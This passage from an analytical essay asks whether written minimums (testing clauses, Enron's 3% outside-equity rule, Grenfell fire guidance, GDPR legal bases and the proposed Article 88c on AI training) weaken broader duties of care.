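Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, tested for such a lasting effect in eight experiments with 500 students in Switzerland. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit above the minimum cost the worker 7 points, and every unit earned the employer 35. In some phases the employer could offer only a wage and a request, which the researchers call a trust contract. In others the employer could add a fine or a bonus of up to 80 points. That is enough to make an effort of up to 12 worthwhile for a selfish worker, so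 any effort above 12 had to be voluntary.

Incentives raised effort while they lasted, at least between strangers. In the first phase, average effort was 6.29 with incentives and 4.51 without. But workers rarely did more than the incentive rewarded. When the fine or bonus was large enough to justify the requested effort, about three-quarters of workers' choices matched the effort that earned them the most. Nearly one in five were the minimum, and hardly any were above the level that earned the most.

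The researchers then took the incentives away and compared these participants with others who had used trust contracts from the start:

| Participants | Effort after incentives ended | Effort in the same phase with trust contracts throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who began with incentives | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| Strangers who began with trust contracts, then had incentives | 2.97 | 4.15 |
| Fixed pairs who began with trust contracts, then had incentives | 12.55 | 16.91 |

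Chance could explain the difference in the middle row, but not those in the other two. So among strangers, experiencing trust before incentives were introduced may have protected goodwill. The fixed pairs also began with trust contracts, but they still ended up more than four units behind.

Most of the drop in effort came from employers offering lower wages, rather than from workers becoming selfish. After a phase with incentives, employers who dealt with strangers paid an average wage of 65 points, against 132 among those who had never used incentives. In fixed pairs the averages were 277 and 391. Workers who gave more than the minimum still repaid a higher wage with higher effort. Gächter and colleagues used regressions to estimate effort at an identical wage of 200 points. At that wage, the difference disappeared in fixed pairs and shrank to 3.49 against 4.63 between strangers, where workers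 who had been through the incentive phase were more likely to choose the minimum.

Employers seem to have taken workers' past effort into account when setting later wages. In the fixed pairs, each extra unit of effort in the incentive phase went with a wage about 20 points higher in the next phase. Workers who had done only what the incentive paid for gave their employers little reason to be generous later.

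Something similar could happen with a testing clause. Managers who see teams pass the required tests and do nothing more may stop allowing time for anything else. Pilots would then get less care because nobody budgets for it, even though the engineers are as conscientious as ever, so lecturing the engineers about their general duty would not address the cause.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the worker's effort in these games benefits the employer, so a worker can respond to a low wage by giving less. An engineer's care during a pilot mostly benefits patients, who didn't set the engineer's pay or budget. Some engineers would protect the patients however their managers treated them. The students also played for two hours and chose effort by picking a number, which is very different from checking medical answers at the end of a long week.

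One small result complicates the argument about silence. Some employers in the fixed pairs could have added a fine or bonus but chose not to. Their workers gave an average effort of 18.4, compared with 14.6 in pairs that never had the option. Leaving out a penalty that everyone knows is available may signal trust rather than exemption. However, the result rests on only about 26 contracts, and the employers who left out the penalty were probably in pairs that were already getting on well. Between strangers, average effort was below 2 when employers made the same choice.

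### Detailed wording and unenforceable promises

A written duty also tells people more precisely what to do than a vague one, and precision might affect effort even when no money depends on it. Eileen Chou, Nir Halevy and two colleagues ran nine experiments on this question, which Chipman (2017) described in an article for Stanford's business school. In one, some online workers signed a contract telling them to work on a page for "exactly 4.5 min" and to concentrate throughout, while others signed one that said "around 4.5 min".

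Across the experiments, workers with looser contracts spent longer on their tasks, had more original ideas, cooperated more and were more likely to return for further work. The researchers think looser wording made people more motivated by giving them a stronger sense of control over their work.

The effect appeared only when the contract still gave workers enough structure, and it did not extend to technical clauses. A safety requirement to run a named test and reach a given score is largely technical, so these experiments give little reason to make it vaguer. They are more relevant to clauses that specify how engineers spend their time.

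Halevy similarly argues that precision helps in clauses that coordinate people, because it makes clear what each side expects, but can backfire in clauses that control how they work. He calls "specificity hurts" a "completely wrong" summary of the findings. A rule that an engineer must tell both clinics before changing the assistant is precise but probably doesn't harm motivation, because it settles who needs to know what.

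Chipman also mentions a 26-page US Department of Defense contract for pastry bakers that fixed the number of chocolate chips in each cookie but never required the cookies to taste good. Nobody seems to have measured whether the cookies were worse as a result.

The best evidence against a general crowding-out effect comes from *Norms and Contracting* (Kessler and Leider, 2011), in which pairs of people agreed on a simple contract before playing one of four games. In one game, each player picked a number from 0 to 10. Every point cost the player 2 units of money and gave the partner 6, so each player would finish with 20 units if both picked 0 and 60 if both picked 10.

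The players could have one of three contracts. The first set an enforceable minimum, such as requiring both to choose at least 1. The second was an unenforceable "handshake" in which both agreed to choose 10. The third combined the two. Because cooperative people might be more willing to accept handshakes, Kessler and Leider had players accept or decline every contract before a computer picked which one was available. They then focused on players who had accepted all three.

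The handshake, a written promise with no enforcement, moved choices towards the generous option in all four games, and the most effective contract always included one. Adding the enforceable minimum to a handshake often made little difference. The combination did worse than the handshake alone in only one game, where players undercut each other on price.

This result fits with the wage experiments better than it first appears to. An employer who threatens a worker with a fine may seem distrustful. Kessler and Leider suggest that the minimum in their games may have done so little harm because it bound both players equally. They also deliberately made the enforceable minimums weak. A company's testing clause is usually closer to the employer's fine, because management writes it and engineers must follow it.

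Nobody checks the duty in the handshake or the one in the opening sentence of the clinic company's policy. But the handshake named an exact number, while the policy's sentence asks only for reasonable care. An equivalent promise about pilots would be something like "we agree that a pharmacist will read every answer before a patient sees it". The experiment is encouraging about promises that specific, but it is much weaker evidence about vague ones.

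### Telling the causes apart inside a company

These causes would have different effects in a company. If the problem is competition for time, care in pilots should fall most in teams that also test releases, especially in the weeks before a deadline, and hardly at all in teams with separate staff for pilots. If people have become less willing, care should fall even in teams with time to spare, and it might stay low after the clause is removed. If managers have become less generous, the pilot budget should shrink before care falls.

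A company could look for these patterns by recording what its teams do in pilots, starting several months before a testing clause takes effect and continuing afterwards. It would want to compare teams that share engineers between the two jobs with teams that do not. It would also have to keep the recording from acting as a check, for example by sampling a few pilots after they end, without consequences for the staff. Otherwise the study would attach a reward to the unchecked task, and the teams would respond to it.

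The pollution studies are the best model for this kind of research because they follow real firms under real rules and measure what happens on more than one pathway. They were possible because factories must report what they release into water and land as well as air.

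## How a stated minimum comes to be treated as enough

A general duty can also weaken on a pathway that has written guidance. Suppose the clinic company now tells teams that a pharmacist should normally review at least 100 of the assistant's answers before a pilot begins. A team picks 100 answers about common adult prescriptions, and the pharmacist finds no mistakes. But one of the two clinics mostly treats children. The team has met the minimum without learning anything about children's doses, so it has probably not taken reasonable care. The engineers may have had time to do more, but they stopped because they thought they had finished.

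A figure like this gradually replaces the duty. A manager can count 100 reviews in a minute but would need to know the clinics to judge whether the reviews covered the right questions. Lawyers prefer to recommend the figure because they can cite the guidance for 100 reviews but would have to defend 300 themselves. Competing companies settle on it too, because one that reviews 300 answers pays for 200 more than its rivals and can't easily show customers the benefit. An inspector who has accepted 100 reviews from twenty companies will find it awkward to demand more from the next one. By then, few people remember that the guidance said "normally" and "at least".

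People may also apply the figure to pathways it was never meant for. A team preparing a version for hospital wards might use it only because nobody has suggested another number.

### The 3% figure in American accounting

American accounting rules require a company to consolidate any entity it controls, which means including the entity's assets and debts in its own accounts. Davis writes in *When to consolidate a special purpose entity* that this requirement also covers special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships that exist for a narrow task, such as owning one building. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules, had given examples of control but had not defined it.

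Much of the early guidance concerned leases. An entity would borrow money, buy a building and lease it to a company, which could then use the building without showing the debt on its balance sheet. To count as independent, the entity needed an outside owner who controlled it and had a substantial investment at risk. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that the investment must be at least 3% of the entity's capital, and that the right level depended on the circumstances. The 3% was therefore a minimum for one of two conditions. In a 2003 study of accounting standards for Congress, SEC staff listed the 3% figure among the profession's "bright lines", or sharp numerical cut-offs, and traced it to guidance on leasing.

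An outside stake of 3% absorbs very little risk. Suppose an entity owns assets worth $100 million, funded by $3 million from an outside investor and $97 million in loans that the company has guaranteed. If the assets lose $10 million, the investor loses $3 million and the company has to cover the other $7 million.

Companies later used special-purpose entities well beyond leasing, largely to get the same accounting result, and they applied the 3% figure there too. In *Improving Standard Setting To Advance the Interests of Investors*, Robert Herdman (2002), the SEC's chief accountant, complained that FASB had not dealt adequately with these entities. He said others had tried to fill the gap, but "without an underlying principle the result has been disappointing". He also described how advisers helped companies follow rules while missing their purpose. For example, investment banks obtained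 accounting opinions on hypothetical deals, which they could use to design real ones.

The energy company Enron made the 3% figure notorious. After Enron collapsed in 2001, William Powers, who chaired the board committee that investigated, presented its findings to the U.S. Senate. In 1997 Enron had set up an entity called Chewco to buy out a partner's stake in an investment fund for $383 million. Enron could not find outside investors, so it financed Chewco almost entirely with debt. The outside equity fell at least $6.6 million short of the 3% minimum, and an Enron employee ran Chewco. Enron still kept both Chewco and the fund off its books. Correcting this cut Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by a total of $405 million and added more than $500 million to its reported debt in each of those years.

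Enron broke the 3% rule with Chewco, although the case is often treated as an example of the rule's weakness. A later set of entities, the Raptors, is a better example of form replacing substance. A partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer supplied the outside equity that was meant to keep the Raptors off Enron's books. Enron used the Raptors to insure its investments against losses. But it had funded them mainly with its own shares, so they could not pay if the shares and the investments both lost value, as happened in late 2000 and early 2001. The Raptors accounted for more than 80% of the pre-tax earnings Enron reported for the second half of 2000.

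The Powers committee also blamed executives for enriching themselves, the board for asking too few questions and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, for failing to give objective advice. A better rule on outside equity would not have fixed those problems.

### Grenfell Tower and the guidance on external walls

England's Building Regulations require external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height, use and position. The government publishes guidance on meeting this requirement in Approved Document B. Under the Building Act 1984, following the guidance counts in a builder's favour in court but does not prove that the building complies. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, examines both the requirement and the guidance in detail.

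In June 2017, a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London that had been renovated with new cladding about a year earlier. The cladding panels were thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that they fuelled the fire. In 2019, the inquiry concluded that the walls broke the regulations because they actively helped the fire to spread.

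Approved Document B recommended that the outside surface of a tall building's walls reach a rating called Class 0. This rating is based on small-scale tests, which show little about how a whole wall will burn. A certification body had stated that the panels could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface. A designer who looked only for that rating would have found it, although the legal requirement applied to the wall as a whole.

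The inquiry recommended that every section of the guidance carry a warning that following it will not necessarily satisfy the law. This suggests that people in the industry had been treating the guidance as the law.

But Grenfell, like Enron, is only a partial example. The guidance also recommended insulation of limited combustibility on tall buildings, and the insulation behind the panels was combustible, so the renovation fell short of part of the stated minimum as well as the general requirement. The inquiry also found that each firm involved assumed someone else was responsible for checking that the materials were safe, which is a different failure from checking them against too low a standard.

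The Grenfell Tower Inquiry placed blame far beyond the renovation, describing the fire as the culmination of "decades of failure by central government" and by other responsible bodies in the construction industry. In a 2001 test for the government, panels of the same type burned violently, but officials did not publish the result or tighten the guidance. The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty among the manufacturers of the cladding and insulation, and criticised the bodies that certified their products. Some of the harm therefore came from a badly chosen minimum, which would have misled even people who read the guidance carefully.

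### Why disasters cannot show how common this is

Official inquiries start from disasters, so they don't cover buildings whose designers followed the guidance and whose walls were safe, or companies that consolidated an entity even though it met the 3% figure.

An inquiry into a disaster cannot show how often projects in general stop at a stated minimum. If eight of ten disasters involved people who had stopped there, but eight in ten of all projects do the same, the disasters are only what one would expect by chance. An inquiry also cannot show what would have happened without the minimum. Without the 3% rule, Enron would still have faced a vague test of control, and might have found it even easier to hide its debts.

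Market-wide figures do not settle the question either. After FASB replaced the 3% rule in January 2003, companies had to consolidate entities from which they took most of the risk and expected gains. Cheney reports in *Post-Enron rules on SPEs could wallop Wall Street* that this would move almost $400 billion of assets onto the balance sheets of just 138 companies. Those companies had not necessarily done anything wrong under the old rule. A speaker at a later U.S. House hearing said that special-purpose entities were widespread and most of their uses were legitimate.

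The SEC's study cites a more systematic source, a 2002 article by Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley that drew on evidence from auditors. The article suggests that under detailed rules, managers are more likely to manipulate reported earnings by restructuring transactions and less likely to do so by bending their judgments. If so, a precise rule may partly replace one kind of evasion with another, and counting only the restructured transactions would overstate the harm the rule does.

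### Whether compliance is a legal defence

In American negligence law, meeting a legal minimum does not settle whether someone took enough care. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence of reasonable care. But a court may still find a person negligent for not taking a further precaution. The main exception is a precaution that would have broken a statute.

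If a law required the clinic company to review 100 answers, the company could tell a jury that it had done so, but the jury could still find it negligent for ignoring children's doses. Legislatures sometimes give compliance more weight, however, and federal rules can override state negligence claims altogether.

Following common industry practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

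Courts have taken a similar view of accounting. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), eight expert witnesses testified that the accounts followed professional standards. An appeals court still upheld the auditors' convictions for fraud, because following those standards was persuasive but not conclusive evidence of good faith.

Even partial protection gives companies a reason to stop at the minimum. According to the SEC's study, having followed the rules will always count as "good facts" for a defendant. Suppose that 15 in every 1,000 pilots with 100 reviews injure a patient, that each injury costs $1 million, and that injured patients win 30% of their lawsuits. The company's expected liability is then $4,500 per pilot. An extra check on children's doses would cut injuries to 5 in 1,000 and patients' chance of winning to 10%, reducing the expected liability to $500.

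The check therefore saves the company $4,000 per pilot and reduces the expected harm to patients by $10,000. If the check costs $6,000, it is worth doing, but the company loses $2,000. A company that cares about its patients or reputation may do it anyway.

Legislators can also make compliance a defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. It protects a defendant who discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. The act names the generative-AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, but accepts other nationally or internationally recognised frameworks.

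The Texas defence is narrower than a general defence for following a framework, because the act, as passed in 2025, links the framework to discovering the violation. The act separately protects defendants who discover violations in other ways, such as through adversarial testing or user feedback. The defence applies to enforcement by the state's attorney general under this act, which gives private individuals no right to sue. It does not protect a company against an ordinary negligence claim by an injured patient. Unlike the 3% figure, the defence came with conditions that legislators chose for the purpose, but companies could still turn it into an unintended safe harbour by relying on it in cases it does not cover.

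### The case for bright lines

A clear number lets people know before they act whether they will comply. It costs little to apply, which matters most to small firms without specialist lawyers, and it leaves an inspector less room to favour one company over another. People who must follow a vague standard also worry that a regulator will judge their honest decisions with hindsight, a concern accountants raised with the SEC.

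Applying the same numerical threshold to everyone can still treat similar cases very differently. Under an old American rule on mergers, a company that bought 90% of another with its own shares could qualify for a favourable accounting method, but a company that bought 89% could not. In the SEC's worked example, the same acquired business would report a yearly income of $300 under the favourable method and $200 under the other, although its cash flows were identical. Companies spent heavily on structuring deals to meet such thresholds.

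But a numerical minimum can also help a weak inspector stand up to a powerful company. The SEC's study cites research suggesting that auditors challenge aggressive accounting more readily when standards are flexible, but this seemed to hold only for experienced auditors at stronger firms. A junior auditor may find it easier to reject an outside stake of 2% when the rule requires 3% than to argue about who really controls an entity. The 3% rule eventually had some effect even at Enron. When the company and its auditor examined Chewco closely in 2001, they found too little outside equity and had little choice but to correct the accounts.

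The SEC's staff concluded that the costs of bright-line tests in accounting inevitably far outweigh the benefits. Their evidence doesn't support so confident a conclusion, since they said in the same study that the costs and benefits of changing the system are extremely difficult to assess. They also did not want to rely on broad principles alone, so they recommended standards that state a clear objective and give enough guidance to apply it, but avoid percentage tests.

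Leaving a percentage out of a standard may not keep people from using one. The study notes that accountants often treated 50% ownership as the threshold for consolidation, although no standard had explicitly set that threshold.

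## Legal bases for using personal data

Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses personal data must tell people which of the six legal bases in Article 6 it relies on. Some bases have more written conditions than others, so a reader can easily and wrongly assume that a basis with fewer conditions carries lighter duties.

Businesses mostly use four of the six:

| Basis | What the text spells out | Rights that depend on the basis |
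|---|---|---|
| Consent | The person must agree freely, specifically and knowingly, and the organisation must be able to prove it | To withdraw at any time; to move the data to another service |
| Contract | The use must be necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps the person asks for beforehand | To move the data to another service |
| Legal obligation | The use must be necessary to comply with a law, and that law must itself be proportionate to its aim | None of these |
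| Legitimate interests | The use must be necessary for an interest that the person's own interests and rights do not override | To object, after which the organisation must stop unless it has compelling grounds |

The other two bases cover public tasks, such as collecting taxes, and emergencies in which someone's life may be at stake. People can see and correct their data whatever the basis, and they can always refuse its use for direct marketing.

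Of the six legal bases in the GDPR, only "legitimate interests" requires the organisation to weigh its own interest against the rights of the people whose data it uses. This balancing test is older than the GDPR, since a 1995 directive had much the same six bases and also attached the test to legitimate interests.

### What consent and contract leave in place

The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR apply whichever legal basis an organisation uses. It must treat people fairly and openly, collect data for stated purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways (purpose limitation), and limit the data to what it needs for those purposes (data minimisation). It must also keep the data accurate and secure, delete it when it is no longer needed, and be able to show that it has done all this (accountability).

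Suppose an online bookshop asks customers to share their location so that its app can tell them whether the nearest branch has a book in stock. Thousands agree, and the shop records their location every minute of the day. Its privacy officer correctly says that the shop does not need a balancing test because it has consent. But the continuous record still breaches data minimisation, because the app needs only one location reading each time a customer opens it.

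In its Guidelines 05/2020 on consent, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejects the wider inference. It writes that obtaining consent "does not negate or in any way diminish the controller's obligations" under the Article 5 principles, particularly fairness, necessity and proportionality. The controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use the data.

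An organisation that relies on a contract as its legal basis must also use personal data proportionately. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket online, so that it could address them properly in its messages. The court found that the company didn't need this information to carry someone by train and could use a neutral greeting instead.

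Consent does exempt an organisation from some tests. An organisation that wants to reuse data for a new purpose normally has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, but it can skip that check if people consent to the new use. The law also deliberately exempts organisations that rely on consent from the balancing test, so the lack of one in the bookshop's files is not a fault. To find a fault, an auditor would have to look at what data the shop collects and how long it keeps it.

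The EDPB presumably included its warning because some organisations treat consent as a release from their other duties. The warning doesn't show how many do, or whether they would have been more careful if the GDPR had no balancing test.

### Impact assessments and lower risks

The GDPR also has a trigger based on risk. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the dangers to people, when a use of data is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The assessment must cover whether the use is necessary and proportionate, so a company that relies on consent for a high-risk use must still examine proportionality in writing.

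Guidelines from 2017, which the EDPB later endorsed, list nine warning signs, such as sensitive data, vulnerable people and large-scale monitoring. A project with two of these signs usually needs an impact assessment. A project with only one may not, but the guidelines state that this does not "diminish controllers' general obligation" to manage the risk. They also state that an organisation has to keep assessing its risks to know when one has become high. Staff who take "no impact assessment required" to mean "no need to think about risk" have no way of noticing when an assessment becomes necessary.

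EU governments want to raise a similar threshold for reporting data breaches. At present, a company must report a breach to its regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that, under the position the governments agreed in October 2026, companies would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. This would deliberately exempt companies from reporting other breaches, but they would still have to secure the data, including after a breach they need not report.

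### Choosing a basis

An organisation that understands its duties can still have a financial reason to prefer one legal basis over another. Suppose the bookshop has a million customers and earns €3 a year from each one whose reading habits it can analyse to plan its stock. If it asks for consent and 40% agree, it earns €1.2 million. If it relies on legitimate interests and 5% object, it earns €2.85 million. If it claims that the analysis is part of its contract with customers, nobody can opt out and it earns €3 million.

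The claim about the contract is weak. But if the shop thinks there is only a 10% chance that a regulator will reject it and impose a €1 million fine, the expected cost is €100,000, and relying on contract is still worth more, at €2.9 million. A shop that knows the law perfectly and cares only about money would choose contract. If the chance of a fine rose to 20%, legitimate interests would be the better choice.

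Choosing a route therefore needs a different remedy from misreading the law's silence about a duty. In this example, reminding the bookshop of its general duties would not change its choice, but more frequent action by the regulator would.

### Meta's changes of basis

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has changed its legal basis for targeted advertising three times since 2018. Before the GDPR took effect that May, it relied on users' consent. Under the new law's stricter rules, users had to be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and a company could no longer safely make a service conditional on consent to data use that the service did not need. Meta made contract the legal basis for most of its data use and required users to accept new terms to keep their accounts.

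The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Meta on the day the GDPR took effect. Meta argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it had promised users. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead regulator, initially accepted that the company could in principle rely on contract as a legal basis. Other national regulators disagreed, and in December 2022 the EDPB overruled the Irish draft decision. The commission announced fines totalling €390 million the following month.

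In April 2023 Meta began relying on legitimate interests and gave users a form for objecting. Three months later the Court of Justice decided case C-252/21, which began with an order from Germany's competition authority. The court held that a company can rely on contract only if using the data is objectively indispensable to providing what it has promised, and doubted that personalised content met this standard. It also held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to personalise advertising with their data without their consent, so their interests override the company's interest in funding its service that way.

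After that, consent was almost the only legal basis Meta had left. In October 2023 the EDPB told the Irish commission to ban Meta from using the other two bases for behavioural advertising. From November, users in Europe could agree to personalised advertising or pay a monthly subscription, which started at €9.99 on the web. The Court of Justice had allowed for "an appropriate fee", but the EDPB said in 2024 that large platforms would in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offered only those two options. In 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for the arrangement under a separate law on large digital platforms.

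Most of this history looks like Meta choosing which legal basis to use. In 2018 it left the basis that had just gained more written duties, and each later change came after a decision against the basis it was using. The changes mattered to users because they could not refuse the use of their data under contract, could object to it under legitimate interests, and could refuse it under the last arrangement only by paying or leaving.

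The Meta case is much weaker evidence of crowding out in the strict sense, which would mean neglecting a general duty on a pathway Meta was allowed to use. The regulators' main finding was that Meta had no right to use the contract pathway for its advertising. The balancing test was also already in the 1995 directive, so comparing the periods before and after 2018 would not show the effect of introducing it.

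A closer example is that the EDPB required the Irish commission to add a finding that Meta had breached the principle of fairness, which applies on every legal basis. This shows that a regulator can enforce a general duty when a company relies on a contract. But the balancing test is to blame for Meta's neglect of that duty only if Meta would have treated users more fairly had the GDPR never spelled out the test for legitimate interests. Nothing in the case supports that. Meta was defending its main source of income, and its lead regulator initially took its side, which is enough to explain what happened.

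The Court of Justice returned to Meta's advertising in October 2024, in a case that Schrems had brought himself. It ruled that data minimisation prevents a social network from using all the data it holds about someone for targeted advertising, without limits on time or type of data. The court did not make this depend on the legal basis, so even valid consent would not have allowed Meta to use the data without those limits.

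The online advertising industry offers better evidence of how firms in general choose a legal basis than a single company's history, because many advertisers publicly declare their basis for each purpose in a shared register. Célestin Matte, Cristiana Santos and Nataliia Bielova studied this register in *Purposes in IAB Europe's TCF* (2020). They judged that many of the purposes needed consent, although the register allowed advertisers to declare legitimate interests. They found that hundreds of advertisers had declared a basis that was probably unlawful.

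In this register, many firms chose the one basis that has a written balancing test, which would be surprising if firms simply avoided the longest list of duties. They may have cared more about not having to ask users first, and a company can write a balancing test itself in an afternoon. The number of duties in the text is therefore a poor guide to which pathway is easiest, at least when one of those duties is to get users' consent.

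The study measured which basis firms declared, not how carefully they handled the data. The register's operators later stopped accepting legitimate interests for personalised advertising, which forced many firms to switch to consent at about the same time. Researchers could compare how much data those firms collected and how long they kept it before and after the change. If firms that switched to consent began to keep data longer than similar firms that had always relied on it, that would suggest consent does work as a release.

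### Training AI on personal data

Developers of AI models have fewer bases to choose from. SealMetrics, a web-analytics company, argues that nobody can collect consent from everyone whose data appears in billions of web pages, and that a developer might have to retrain a model whenever someone withdrew consent. Developers also have no contract with most of those people, which leaves legitimate interests as the remaining basis. A social network that trains on its own members' posts, however, can ask them for consent.

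The Irish regulator asked the EDPB in 2024 how developers could show that legitimate interests was an appropriate basis. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) begins from the position that no legal basis ranks above another. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must then pass three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot that assists users can qualify.
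2. The use of data must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. The amount of personal data matters here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest.

The third step, the balancing test, depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. That depends on factors such as whether they made the data public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether they know their data is online. Someone who posted about an illness on a small support forum ten years ago would probably not expect the post to end up in a training set.

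If the balancing test seems to go against the developer, the developer can add protections to reduce the effect on people. But the EDPB warns against counting measures that the GDPR already requires, such as encrypting training data. Letting people opt out without giving a reason could count, because the ordinary right to object is narrower. A developer that relies on consent still has a duty to encrypt its training data, but the unconditional opt-out is an extra measure for the balancing test.

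The opinion's guidance on choosing a basis covers only legitimate interests, because the Irish regulator asked about no other basis. A company that turned this guidance into a checklist would have a detailed page on legitimate interests and nothing on consent or contract.

A developer can also operate outside the GDPR's pathways if its model is anonymous, meaning that the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running such a model as long as that involves no personal data. If a customer types personal details into the model, the GDPR applies to those details. A company's claim that its model is anonymous therefore does not cover what it does with its customers' conversations.

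### The Commission's Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show that their use of personal data was necessary and passed a balancing test. They would also have to provide safeguards, including data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object.

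The article attached these safeguards, including data minimisation and an unconditional right to object, to legitimate interests alone. The unconditional right to object would be new and would exist only where the law created it, but data minimisation already applies on every legal basis. Because the article listed the two together, a careless reader could wrongly infer that a company training AI on the basis of consent or contract has no duty to minimise data.

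This risk is an inference from the article's structure, and nobody can observe its effect because the article never became law. A lawyer would be unlikely to make the mistake, since the Article 5 principles are among the first things people learn about the GDPR. The mistake is easier to imagine in a company's internal checklist, where one line reads "legitimate interests: minimise data, inform people, let them object" and another reads "consent: obtain consent".

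*The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary critical of the proposal by the digital-rights network EDRi, warns instead that a specific rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable. On this view, the danger lies on the pathway the article names, where a company might assume that legislators have already settled the balancing test in its favour and treat it as a formality.

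The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 press release issued with the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, calls a specific provision on legitimate interests unnecessary because developers can already rely on that legal basis in some cases. In their full opinion, the regulators asked that the provision at least name the three-step test if legislators kept it.

Supporters of Article 88c wanted certainty. EAIF (2026) welcomes the article as clarifying that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. An EDPB opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, and a start-up deciding whether to build a model in Europe may reasonably want something firmer. But the article would have made only the first of the three steps certain. Most of the uncertainty is in the other two, because they depend on the facts of each case.

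Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services. Of these, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent, although the law already allows this in some cases. They were giving opinions on policy, so the survey doesn't show which legal basis their own firms use or how carefully they apply it.

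### The position of the Council

EU governments, which negotiate together in the Council, first rejected Article 88c and then revived it. In March 2026, Latvia objected that the new articles threatened the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that spring that the governments' draft of 15 April explicitly opposed Article 88c. Denmark complained in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without the article it was hard to see any real simplification for AI.

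By September the provision was back in a leaked draft, now as Article 88 bis. The teachers' union federation ETUCE objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped several of the Commission's safeguards, including the exclusion for children and the protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. ETUCE accepts that the ordinary balancing test, which gives children's interests special weight, would remain, but considers it too general to protect pupils.

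Deleting a safeguard from a specific article leaves the general duty behind it in force, so Article 5 would still require data minimisation in schools if Article 88c no longer mentioned it. The unconditional right to object, also on ETUCE's list, would be lost because nothing else in the GDPR would replace it. Still, a company's lawyer could later cite the deletion of minimisation as evidence that legislators wanted lighter duties for AI. That argument would not exist if the Commission had never listed minimisation.

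Governments' ambassadors agreed the final position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). According to Cornelißen, it applies safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. If the final law does the same, a company could not plausibly claim that the safeguards apply only to processing based on legitimate interests.

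noyb's *AI*, the privacy group's response two days later, dismisses the references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires organisations to put their legal duties into practice. They add nothing, noyb argues, because both articles would apply anyway.

As noyb says, the new wording clearly repeats a duty that already exists under Article 24. Repeating it can still be useful, because it removes the reason to infer an exemption from silence. The right to object is less straightforward. Apart from direct marketing, Article 21 currently gives that right only where the legal basis is legitimate interests or a public task. People would gain something if the new wording extends the right to processing based on contract or consent, but noyb is right if it only refers back to Article 21 with all its limits. Negotiators could add a sentence to clarify which is meant.

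The larger dispute is whether the balancing test would still apply. noyb says that using personal data in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, whereas Cornelißen says the test remains because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the GDPR better, since a legitimate interest is only the first of three steps. Schrems says more carefully that the profits of AI companies would "typically" win, which is a prediction about how regulators and courts would apply the test. He may be correct, and a regulator that already lacks the staff to challenge AI companies would find it harder to do so with this article in force.

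None of this is law. According to Rijo, Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October and had more than 1,000 amendments to consider. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February 2027. Only then can the two sides negotiate a final text, and either could still change or remove the article.

### A deliberate exemption in the United Kingdom

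The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 deliberately removes the balancing test from one pathway. It adds a legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests" to the UK GDPR, covering a closed list of purposes such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies, protecting national security and safeguarding children and vulnerable adults. An organisation that uses data for one of these purposes does not have to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned.

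The government worried that organisations were hesitating over the balancing test when they needed to act quickly. If a sports club suspects that a coach is abusing a child, few people would want it to write an assessment of the coach's privacy interests before calling social services. Parliament in effect did the balancing in advance for a small set of cases. Ministers can add cases, but they must first consider people's rights and children's need for special protection.

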